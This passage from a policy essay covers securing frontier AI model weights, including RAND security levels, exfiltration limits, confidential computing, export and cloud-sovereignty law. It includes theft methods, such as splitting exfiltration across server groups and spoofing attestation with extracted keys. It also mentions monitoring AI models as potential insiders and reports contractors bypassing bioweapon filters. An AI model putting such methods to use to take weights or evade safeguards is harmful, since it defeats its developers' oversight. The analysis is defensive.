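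Ageing reduces a model's commercial value more than its potential for misuse. A criminal can use any model that is good enough for the crime, even if it is no longer good enough for a company to compete with. A stolen model that can break into a company's network stays just as capable when a better one appears, and becomes less dangerous only if the company improves its defences, perhaps with the help of newer models. Some defences cannot be improved as fast as software, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might remain dangerous for many years. The thief can also train the stolen model further, or use its outputs to train another.

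The fast ageing of stolen weights doesn't help a government that acts late, either. If the benefit a thief gets from them halves every six months, the thief gets half of the total benefit in the first six months and three-quarters in the first year. A government that discovers the theft after a year is too late to prevent most of the harm. The American removal programme, by comparison, was still clearing base stations six years after Congress created it, and each one was still worth removing.

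## Protecting weights from theft by outsiders and insiders

A developer cannot take back stolen weights, so it has to prevent the theft or interrupt it before the thief has copied the whole file. Most discussion of how to do this uses a scale RAND introduced in 2024. It runs from Security Level 1 (SL1), which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most of the strongest state operations. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at or just below SL3, a level RAND designed to stop criminals and insiders rather than foreign intelligence services.

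### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, then listed the measures a developer would need against each class. The list for each class includes the measures for every class below it.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Resources behind the attack | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
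| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, a record of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's own access | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
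| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

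RAND also asked for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure would not expose the weights. It estimated that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 SL4-class attacks a year.

RAND researchers identified 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine groups. An attacker can exploit software flaws, steal passwords, break the login system, find a less protected copy, attack the specialised software that runs AI models, eavesdrop, enter the building, compromise a supplier or recruit an employee. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight are probably feasible only for states.

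Strong protection against one route of theft does not make up for leaving another open. A developer may encrypt every server and still have its weights stolen because a researcher left a copy on a test machine.

The levels rest largely on the judgement of 32 experts whom RAND interviewed. They mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as benchmarks and gave no procedure for certifying a company, so a company's rating depends on who assesses it and what they can see.

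### Developers' security in 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to state hackers. The newspaper's two sources placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not verify the report.

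Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, but it does little to weaken the main point, because Anthropic had made a similar admission itself. In an August risk report, it described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several software flaws unknown to the software's makers. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, though it presumably has less evidence about its competitors' defences than about its own.

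Developers publish some of their security goals. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Developers leave most details out of such documents because publishing them would help attackers, so outsiders cannot check whether the controls work.

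Developers must also consider their own models as possible insiders, since the models work on company systems as coding agents. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 deals with harm the model might cause by its own actions, and it covers weight security together with Anthropic's monitoring of the model's coding work.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one case of unauthorised access to a frontier model, which Anthropic has confirmed. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, though they did not take any weights. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, after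 the route had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes.

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so this is weak evidence that no theft has happened, just as the failure to find a Huawei backdoor is weak evidence that none exists. The two known leaks of leading models probably did not involve hacking. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had early access, and the LLaMA leak followed Meta's release to approved researchers. A developer's own security may therefore matter less than the security of the least careful organisation it gives the weights to.

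### Few copies and limits on outgoing data

A developer can give thieves fewer places to attack by keeping fewer copies of the weights. RAND considers this a condition for most other defences, since a developer can't monitor copies it has forgotten. But a frontier model has to exist in several places, because researchers experiment with it, employees use it, and the public service may run it in many data centres at once. Some customers also want a copy on their own premises, where the developer has to rely on the customer's security.

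Limiting outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the file. Consider a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, or eight bits:

10¹² weights × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits

Copying the one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team many more chances to notice the theft.

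Weights are difficult to protect because a model has to send out its answers. If a user receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the answer uses 1,600 bits per second. A one-megabit-per-second connection can then serve about 625 users at once. A service with a million simultaneous users sends out 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief could try to hide the stolen file in that traffic.

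The developer can instead set a separate limit for each group of machines that holds a copy of the model. A group that serves a few hundred users needs only about a megabit per second. But a thief who controls 100 such groups can take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about 22 hours. Rounding each weight to four bits before sending it halves that time, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. A network limit also cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

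Some of RAND's experts considered these limits an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to the service. Judging by the arithmetic, the limits seem to work best for weights in storage or in a small research group, and worst for a popular public service.

### Separation of duties and vetted staff

Some employees need powerful access to do their jobs, but separation of duties prevents anyone from using it alone. An engineer who wants to move a weight file has to ask a colleague, who checks the reason before approving the transfer, and a separate team keeps the logs. At SL3, RAND also wants staff to work through software that answers their queries but cannot copy the file.

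A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters too. Suppose that one administrator in 100 would help a thief, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat, and that any two who were willing could find each other. The chance that a theft is possible would be:

| People with access | One person can copy the weights | Two people have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
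| 20 | 18% | 2% |

A two-person rule achieves a lot in a small group but little in a large one. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and a real intelligence service would choose whom to approach rather than rely on chance. Still, the calculation supports the experts who told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others replied that this was unnecessary or infeasible. The disagreement matters less if software prevents copying, because more people can then work with a model without being able to take it.

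Background checks can reveal debts, a false identity or undisclosed foreign ties, but they are less useful against recruitment that happens later. RAND points out that spies do not have to tell an employee whom they work for. A spy can pose as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks the company should be more open. States can also train candidates for years before they apply, or threaten an employee's relatives abroad. For these reasons, RAND adds continuous monitoring at SL3 and occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4.

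Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would require developers to isolate systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, concluded that developers should be required to do more.

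### Confidential computing

Encryption protects a weight file on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. An administrator who controls the machine can then normally read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a protected area of the hardware, where the chip blocks the operating system and administrators from reading the contents.

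The developer also needs to know that a distant machine really has this protection before sending it the key. Remote attestation provides the evidence. With a foreign cloud company as host, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the host and keeps the key.
2. The host starts the protected area on its machine and loads the software that will run the model.
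3. The chip computes a hash of this software. It signs the hash, together with a random number that the developer has just sent, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The developer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the software it approved, and checks for its random number, which shows that the host is not replaying an old answer.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights in a form that only this protected area can open.
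6. The protected area decrypts the weights and answers users' requests.

With attestation, a second copy of the weights matters much less, because the host has only an encrypted version and cannot read it without the key. The developer can also refuse to resend the key when the machine restarts, which gives the developer some control over a model in another country.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step for weight security, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production use. Nvidia's main AI chips have supported it since the H100 generation.

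The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025 a team of American university researchers published an attack, TEE.fail. They placed a device between a processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass the check in step 4, and the developer would then send that machine the key to the weights. Intel does not claim to protect against such physical attacks. That is reasonable if the developer trusts the host and fears a dishonest employee with remote access, but it is much less reassuring if the host, or the government of the country where it operates, might want the weights.

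RAND's estimates also assume that a foreign state has to act in secret. A state that controls the territory around a data centre can openly send in police or seize the machines, and then has plenty of time to try to extract the weights. Confidential computing therefore reduces the risk of using a distrusted host but does not eliminate it.

The developer also has to trust its own software and the chip's manufacturer. If the approved program contains a flaw that lets a user extract the weights, the program will still pass attestation. These protections also don't prevent distillation, which uses only a model's answers. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

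### Research ideas outside the weight file

Even perfect protection for the weights would not protect the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by another RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how a developer could protect these methods, which include model designs, ways of preparing data and training techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power.

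A stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it. But the idea can improve every later model, whereas the weights give the thief only one.

Limits on outgoing data are almost useless for protecting ideas. A page of notes with 3,000 characters contains about 24,000 bits, which a one-megabit-per-second connection carries in about a fortieth of a second. An employee can also memorise the page. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas also exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

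The study lists 44 routes to these ideas, six of them new. An attacker might question an employee at a conference, approach a former employee or read a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The 20 experts who took part considered recruiting and questioning people the most serious threat.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, fits this concern. According to American prosecutors, Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text from confidential files about Google's AI data centres into a notes app on a company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. Ding had ordinary access to the files and took no weights, so most of the defences above would not have stopped the theft.

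The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, where each researcher learns only what their own project requires. This imposes little burden at the lower security levels. Protection against leading states would also involve strict travel rules, shielded rooms and checks on what staff publish, and the highest level includes on-site living quarters. Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different projects, so protecting ideas this way could slow a developer considerably. A government that controls weights tightly should therefore expect some of the knowledge behind them to spread anyway.

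### Remote maintenance in telecoms

The closest telecom parallel to an untrustworthy host is the supplier's maintenance engineer. To work remotely on an operator's network, the engineer needs privileged access, which is permission to change how the system works. A cloud company's administrators have similar powers over the machines that hold a model's weights.

Britain regulates this access whatever the supplier's nationality. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which also gave ministers the power to restrict Huawei, requires operators of public networks to identify security risks, reduce them and prepare for breaches. An operator that buys only from Ericsson and Nokia has the same duties as one that still uses Huawei equipment. Operators remain responsible when they pay another company to run part of their network.

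Regulations made in 2022 make these general duties specific. Operators must keep records of access to their most sensitive functions for at least 13 months. They may not let anyone reach certain monitoring tools from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Under a more detailed government code of practice for larger operators, privileged access should be temporary and tied to a particular job, and the operator should control what an outside company's accounts can do. For example, when a base station fails, the operator opens an account for the manufacturer's engineer, records the repair and closes the account afterwards.

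Ofcom, the communications regulator, can inspect operators and demand information from them. It can fine an operator up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues. An operator may depart from the code of practice but must explain why to Ofcom.

These rules would transfer well to companies that host weights. Tight control of outside accounts might have prevented Anthropic's problem with its contractors, or at least revealed it sooner. A telecom engineer does harm mainly by changing the network, and an operator with good records can often find and reverse the change. But the main danger for AI hosts is that an administrator steals the weights, which requires only reading them. Although records will later show who took the file, nobody can get it back. AI hosts therefore need controls that prevent copying.

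An engineer usually has to see a telecom network's settings to repair it, but an administrator can replace a failed server without reading the model weights on it. Confidential computing can therefore remove administrators' ability to read the weights, which they don't need for their work.

### Legal duties on AI developers

The main laws on frontier AI cover security in much less detail than the British telecom rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply.

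| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Main duty on weights | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Provide adequate security; signatories also follow the code |
| Who sets the level of security | The developer | The developer | The developer, above a minimum in the code |
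| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws mainly require disclosure. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but a developer can comply with only modest security if that is all its framework promises. The maximum fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer.

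California's reporting rule has a bigger gap, because a developer must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it for espionage, the developer might never have to tell the state. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, covering thefts that showed an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

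Of the three, only the EU sets a real security requirement. "Adequate" is vague, but the Commission can dispute how a developer interprets it. The code is more specific. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. They must keep a register of everywhere they store unreleased weights, encrypt the files, and check the backgrounds of people who could gain access, or take other measures that achieve the same goal. The code drops the security duties for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

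The code's minimum roughly corresponds to SL3. Anthropic's decision to treat sophisticated insiders as out of scope may be hard to reconcile with it, depending on how the Commission reads the word "insiders". The code leaves it to developers to decide whether they should also plan for attacks by states. (An American rule of January 2025, which the government withdrew before it took effect, would have set security conditions for foreign data centres that hold advanced weights.)

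Leaving the level open has some arguments in its favour: RAND's experts could not agree on what would stop a state, and a detailed law could oblige developers to buy defences that soon become outdated. Britain partly avoids this problem by putting the general duty in an Act and the technical details in a code that ministers can revise. A regulator with power to inspect would also settle factual disputes such as the one between Anthropic and RAND's assessors, who had to judge the company from outside.

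American policy is inconsistent. The June 2026 export order was meant to keep Anthropic's models from foreign military intelligence agencies, but neither California's law nor New York's requires Anthropic to be able to stop those agencies from stealing them.

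## Cloud sovereignty rules and who may host a model

A company may have to hand over the contents of even a well-guarded data centre if a government with power over the company orders it to. European governments have argued about this problem for years in ordinary cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70% of the European market. These governments have responded with cloud sovereignty rules, which make the use of a cloud service depend on where it runs, who owns it and which states' laws bind its operator. Officials wrote these rules to protect customers' data, but the rules would also affect who may host an AI model for a European ministry.

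### Why the location of data does not settle control

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which took effect on 23 March 2018. According to ActuIA, the Act lets American authorities demand data that any company under American jurisdiction controls, even if the company stores it abroad.

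The Act gives the American government only limited access to European data. A judge must approve any request for the content of files or messages, on evidence that they relate to a specific serious crime, Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified under oath in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). American intelligence agencies can also collect foreigners' communications from American providers under a separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Companies can disclose little about those requests, and Google's representative said its reports give only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

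On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing heard testimony from Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that the senators asked whether he could guarantee that data from UGAP, which buys services for French schools and town halls, would never go to the American government without French consent. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, in the translation by All About Industries.

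Carniaux was describing a legal duty, not admitting to a transfer. De Bilbao later testified that Microsoft had never given foreign authorities data from a French public body, though she knew of one case involving a private company in the previous three years. At the same hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, a member of parliament, asked the three American companies whether they would have to comply with an order once they had lost every appeal. Google's representative said the company obeys the judges of every country where it operates. The Microsoft and Amazon representatives avoided answering yes or no, and pointed to their companies' records and to technical barriers. The testimony suggests that such transfers are rare, but that the companies could not lawfully refuse a final order.

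Technical barriers can help. If the customer encrypts its files and keeps the key, the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This is harder with an AI model, which has to process a readable prompt, so the host would need confidential computing to keep its own administrators from reading the prompt.

Encryption also does not keep a service running. The CLOUD Act deals with access to data, but the US government can use sanctions and export controls to make a company stop serving a customer. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic applied to the company regardless of where its servers were.

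### French ownership limits

France addresses the problem with rules about who owns the host. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet strict technical and legal conditions. Since 2022, to qualify, a provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders based outside the EU may not hold more than 24% each or 39% together. If two American funds each owned 20% of a French cloud company, both would be below the individual limit, but their combined 40% would disqualify the company.

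These limits exclude the American cloud companies, as Google's representative acknowledged to the inquiry, but still allow American technology. Google supplies the software for S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, and has an observer's seat on the S3NS board with no vote or veto. Microsoft supplies technology to Bleu, a company created by Orange and Capgemini, and says it owns no shares in Bleu and does not control its operations. S3NS won its qualification in December 2025, after five years of work.

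This separation protects a French customer from only some American orders. An American court cannot easily order S3NS to hand over files, but the American government could forbid Google to send S3NS new software. The service would then become outdated, much as a Huawei network would without updates.

Since 2023 the French government has required ministries to use SecNumCloud only for data that is particularly sensitive and whose exposure could cause serious harm, for example to public order or health. France's audit court found that ministries had no common method for deciding which data qualified, according to a March 2026 hearing record of the Assemblée nationale.

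The national health data platform shows how a temporary choice of host can last. France created the platform in 2019 and put it on Microsoft's cloud. The Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* reports that Microsoft was supposed to host it for two years, but the government never carried out its plan to leave. A French alternative had appeared to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. In 2026 the platform chose a French provider, Scaleway, a witness told the Assemblée nationale in April.

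### The stalled EU certificate

The EU tried to settle the ownership question for all its members through a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began drafting it after the Commission requested it in 2019. Later drafts borrowed from SecNumCloud by requiring providers seeking the highest rating to have their headquarters in the EU and be protected from foreign laws.

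France, Italy and Spain supported these criteria. The Netherlands, several other member states and American industry groups opposed them, partly because the criteria would cut European customers off from leading services. A 2024 draft removed the criteria, and European companies including Airbus and Deutsche Telekom objected. The member states never agreed on a text.

The certificate had still not been adopted when the Commission presented the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) argues that certification can deal with technical security but is unsuited to sovereignty concerns. The Commission therefore put ownership and foreign control into a separate law, and plans to resume work on the certificate. This may make the certificate easier to finish, but it moves the political disagreement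 into the new law.

### The four levels in the 2026 proposal

The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give the tests for each level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
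| Staff | Support may come from abroad, with safeguards | Staff work in the EU; the buyer may ask for EU citizens | EU citizens, with clearance for classified work | As level 3 |
| Ownership | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed if the provider can block interference | No foreign control, except from approved countries | No foreign control |
| Software | No test of who controls it | Foreign software allowed, with audits of security-relevant code and a plan to replace it | As level 2 | No foreign company may control its development or maintenance |
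| Who checks | The provider | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its parent and its parent's government cannot read customers' data, interrupt the service or make the provider apply foreign sanctions that EU law does not accept. From level 2 upwards, the provider also may not let a foreign company train AI on data from the service.

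A foreign-controlled provider fails even level 1 if its home country makes companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, so this test would probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds from the public sector without naming China. American-owned clouds would probably pass it.

Under the ownership test, auditors would examine every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and look for veto rights, loans and long supply contracts that give an outsider similar power. This test is more flexible than France's fixed percentages, but its outcome is harder for a company to predict. The tests don't cover hardware, so a level 4 service could use American chips.

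The Commission could open level 3 to providers from an approved country. The country would have to:

- have a Commission decision that it protects personal data adequately
- have no powers over the provider that conflict with EU limits on foreign access to non-personal data
- have no power to make the provider disrupt its service or apply sanctions that EU law does not accept
- have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology
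- keep its market open to EU cloud services
- give EU providers equivalent access to public contracts

The United States has a data protection decision for companies that join a transatlantic scheme, but it would struggle to meet the conditions on access, disruption and technology. The CLOUD Act lets it demand data held abroad. Mondaq notes that the US order to Anthropic came nine days after the Commission presented the package. The order showed that the United States could cut off an AI service. A strict reading of the conditions could also exclude other allies, since most governments can restrict their companies' exports.

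### Who would have to use which level

Member states would assess their public services within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that. They would identify activities that help preserve "public order" in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. The Commission could overrule a member state's choice of level, and its guidance would have to explain when states should use the highest level for their most critical work, including defence.

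If an assessment required a public body to change provider, the body would have at most 12 months to move. The French health platform took about seven years to choose a replacement for Microsoft, though much of that delay was political. In exceptional cases, a public body could avoid the rules if no adequate recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Ministries might use these exceptions often, because few European providers can run the largest AI models.

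Private companies could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make them compulsory in critical sectors, so a hospital group or power company might face comparable rules.

The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament and the Council must both agree to it and may change it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). In November, members of the Parliament were pressing to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign clouds, Euronews reported in *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Most of the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

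### Too strict or too weak

American industry objects that the proposal discriminates by nationality and could fragment the market. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, states the position of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google. The proposal does discriminate at level 4, where a foreign-owned company fails however well it protects its customers. The fear of fragmentation also has some basis. Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, points out that member states could assign the same activity to different levels, and that public bodies might delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

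Supporters can reply that the rules apply to public purchasing and leave foreign companies free to sell to private customers. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, describes the approach as based on risk and procurement, not on excluding foreign providers. This description fits levels 1 and 2, which an American company can meet through a European subsidiary. It fits the higher levels less well, because ownership determines whether a provider qualifies unless the Commission approves the owner's country.

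In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and Zuzanna Warso conclude that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. They argue that the Commission calls dependence a problem of sovereignty but treats it as one of information security. They also criticise the "public order" threshold. A town library or a culture ministry would probably fall below it and need only level 1, where an American provider can assess itself.

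These criticisms are compatible, because the proposal is strict for a small group of sensitive services and permissive for the rest. EU providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. European companies may gain little from the new rules if governments assign most work to levels 1 and 2, but assigning most of it to levels 3 and 4 may force ministries to give up services that no European company can yet match.

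### One ministry and three ways to host a model

Suppose an American developer wants to sell a European interior ministry a closed-weight frontier model for summarising police files. The developer could run the model in the United States, rent machines in an American cloud company's European data centre, or give the weights to a European-owned host. The table assumes the ministry buys the model as a cloud service.

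| | From the United States | American company's European data centre | European-owned host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Only through an EU company, and if the ministry explicitly asks for hosting abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Level 2 | No | Possibly, if the provider can block American interference | Yes, if it can audit and replace the software |
| Level 3 | No | Only if the Commission approves the United States | Yes, if the developer neither controls the host nor provides support |
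| Level 4 | No | No | Probably not |

An interior ministry's police work would need at least level 2, which rules out hosting in the United States. An American-owned data centre in Europe is harder to judge. Amazon told the French inquiry that only European staff run the daily operations of its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, and that the service could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. An auditor might accept that as protection against a sudden shutdown. But Amazon still owns the service, so the auditor would have to decide whether staff in Europe could refuse an order that binds their parent company.

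A European host could reach level 3 with an American model, much as S3NS runs Google's software. The host would have to block any feature that lets the developer tamper with the model or switch it off remotely. It would also have to audit the source code of security-relevant components. That requirement can apply to the program that runs the model, but not to the weights, which have no source code.

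Whether an American model can qualify for level 4 depends partly on whether its weights count as software. The tests cover "software", which EU law defines as computer code, and do not mention model weights. A lawyer could argue that weights are data, not code, which might let a European host run an American model at level 4. That would defeat the purpose of the level, because the developer alone decides how the next version behaves. If weights count as software, the American model fails. Even a European model might fail on a strict reading of the tests, since it would probably run on Nvidia chips, which need driver software that Nvidia controls. Lawmakers should specify whether weights count as software before ministries start signing contracts.

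### What the developer and its government lose

When the model runs in the United States, the developer gives up no control and the ministry carries all the risk. The American government can order the developer to end the service, and can seek access to the police files.

When the weights move to an American cloud company's data centre in Europe, the developer has to trust that company's security, and the American government loses its exclusive power over the place where they are stored. European police could enter the building with a court order. Washington can still give orders to both the developer and the cloud company, since both are American. But if the cloud service has level 2 recognition, the cloud company has promised that such orders cannot interrupt the service. An American order to stop the service would then force the company to break either American law or the conditions of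 its recognition.

The developer gives up the most control when it hands the weights to a European-owned host. It cannot monitor for misuse, because records of the ministry's use of the model count as customer data and must stay in Europe. It can correct a dangerous fault only if the host installs the update. The American government has no direct authority over the host, so after the transfer it can only pressure the developer, for instance by forbidding it to supply the next version.

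The developer might try to recover some control through contractual rights to inspect the host, approve its customers and suspend the service. Each right brings the developer closer to the kind of control that auditors look for. The host could therefore lose its level 3 recognition if the contract is strict enough to satisfy the American government.

Confidential computing has the same difficulty. The developer can protect the weights from the host by withholding the key to them when a machine restarts, but withholding it can also shut down the ministry's service. This gives the American government a way to cut off the customer.

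Cloud sovereignty conflicts with control of weights mainly because the buyer wants a service that the supplier's government cannot stop or read data from, while that government wants to be able to stop the service and to be sure that nobody copies the weights. In the 5G dispute, a European government could protect itself from China simply by buying from Ericsson. China had sold the base stations willingly and did not ask to keep control of them. But a European ministry that wants a closed American model needs the consent of the developer, and perhaps of Washington.

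As a compromise, the developer could place the key in a tamper-resistant device at the European site. The device would release the key to approved machines without contacting the developer each time, and neither side could change its rules alone. The ministry would be safe from a remote shutdown of the version it already had, and the host could not easily copy the weights. But the American government would have to give up its power to stop that version, even if it later proved dangerous. The arrangement would also rely on hardware that a determined state might break open.

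With an open-weight model this conflict disappears, although ministries may find that the best open model is less capable than the one they wanted.

### Hosting American models in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has accepted a different bargain, in which American companies keep much of the control over machines on its territory. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, the kind of equipment at issue in the Huawei dispute, to satisfy its American partners and gain access to American AI.

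Microsoft and G42 also signed security commitments, which they developed with both governments. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a later phase could involve exporting model weights. He described a possible "vault within a vault", a separate part of a data centre with restricted access. Microsoft could seek damages in a London arbitration court if G42 broke its promises. The threat of damages might deter misuse of the service, but damages would not make stolen weights secret again.

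In May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a larger project, a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is building it, and the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle are to run a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE. The partners planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

| | Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | The Abu Dhabi campus |
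|---|---|---|
| Who provides the buildings | Microsoft, with some capacity from G42's subsidiary Khazna | G42 |
| Who operates the machines | Microsoft | American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle |
| Who guards them | Microsoft controls access under American licence conditions | Not disclosed in detail |
| Whether weights are there | Very probably | Necessary for any model the campus runs |

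In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using chips in the UAE to provide its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. This strongly suggests that closed weights were already in the country. Microsoft did not say which versions it kept there or how it protected them. American officials had reportedly required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under American arms embargoes and anyone on the Entity List.

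Washington can accept this arrangement more easily than a European-owned host. An American company operates the machines and needs American permission for more chips, so the government can punish a breach by refusing the next shipment. The UAE gets computing power sooner than it would by building its own industry, but it gets little protection from an American decision to stop the service. Under the EU proposal's tests, a similar arrangement in Europe would fail level 3 unless the Commission approved the United States.

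The host state could still seize the machines even if an American company operates them. The UAE controls the land, the police and the power supply, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. To prevent a seizure, the American government is relying on locks, encryption and the UAE's interest in getting more chips in the future. That interest could weaken if the UAE found another supplier.

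Outsiders cannot judge how well the safeguards work, because the companies and governments have published only summaries of the security terms. Under Europe's proposed system, the Commission would disclose somewhat more. It would keep a public register of recognised services, and any service that lost recognition would stay listed for five years.

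## Export licences for weights and for remote access

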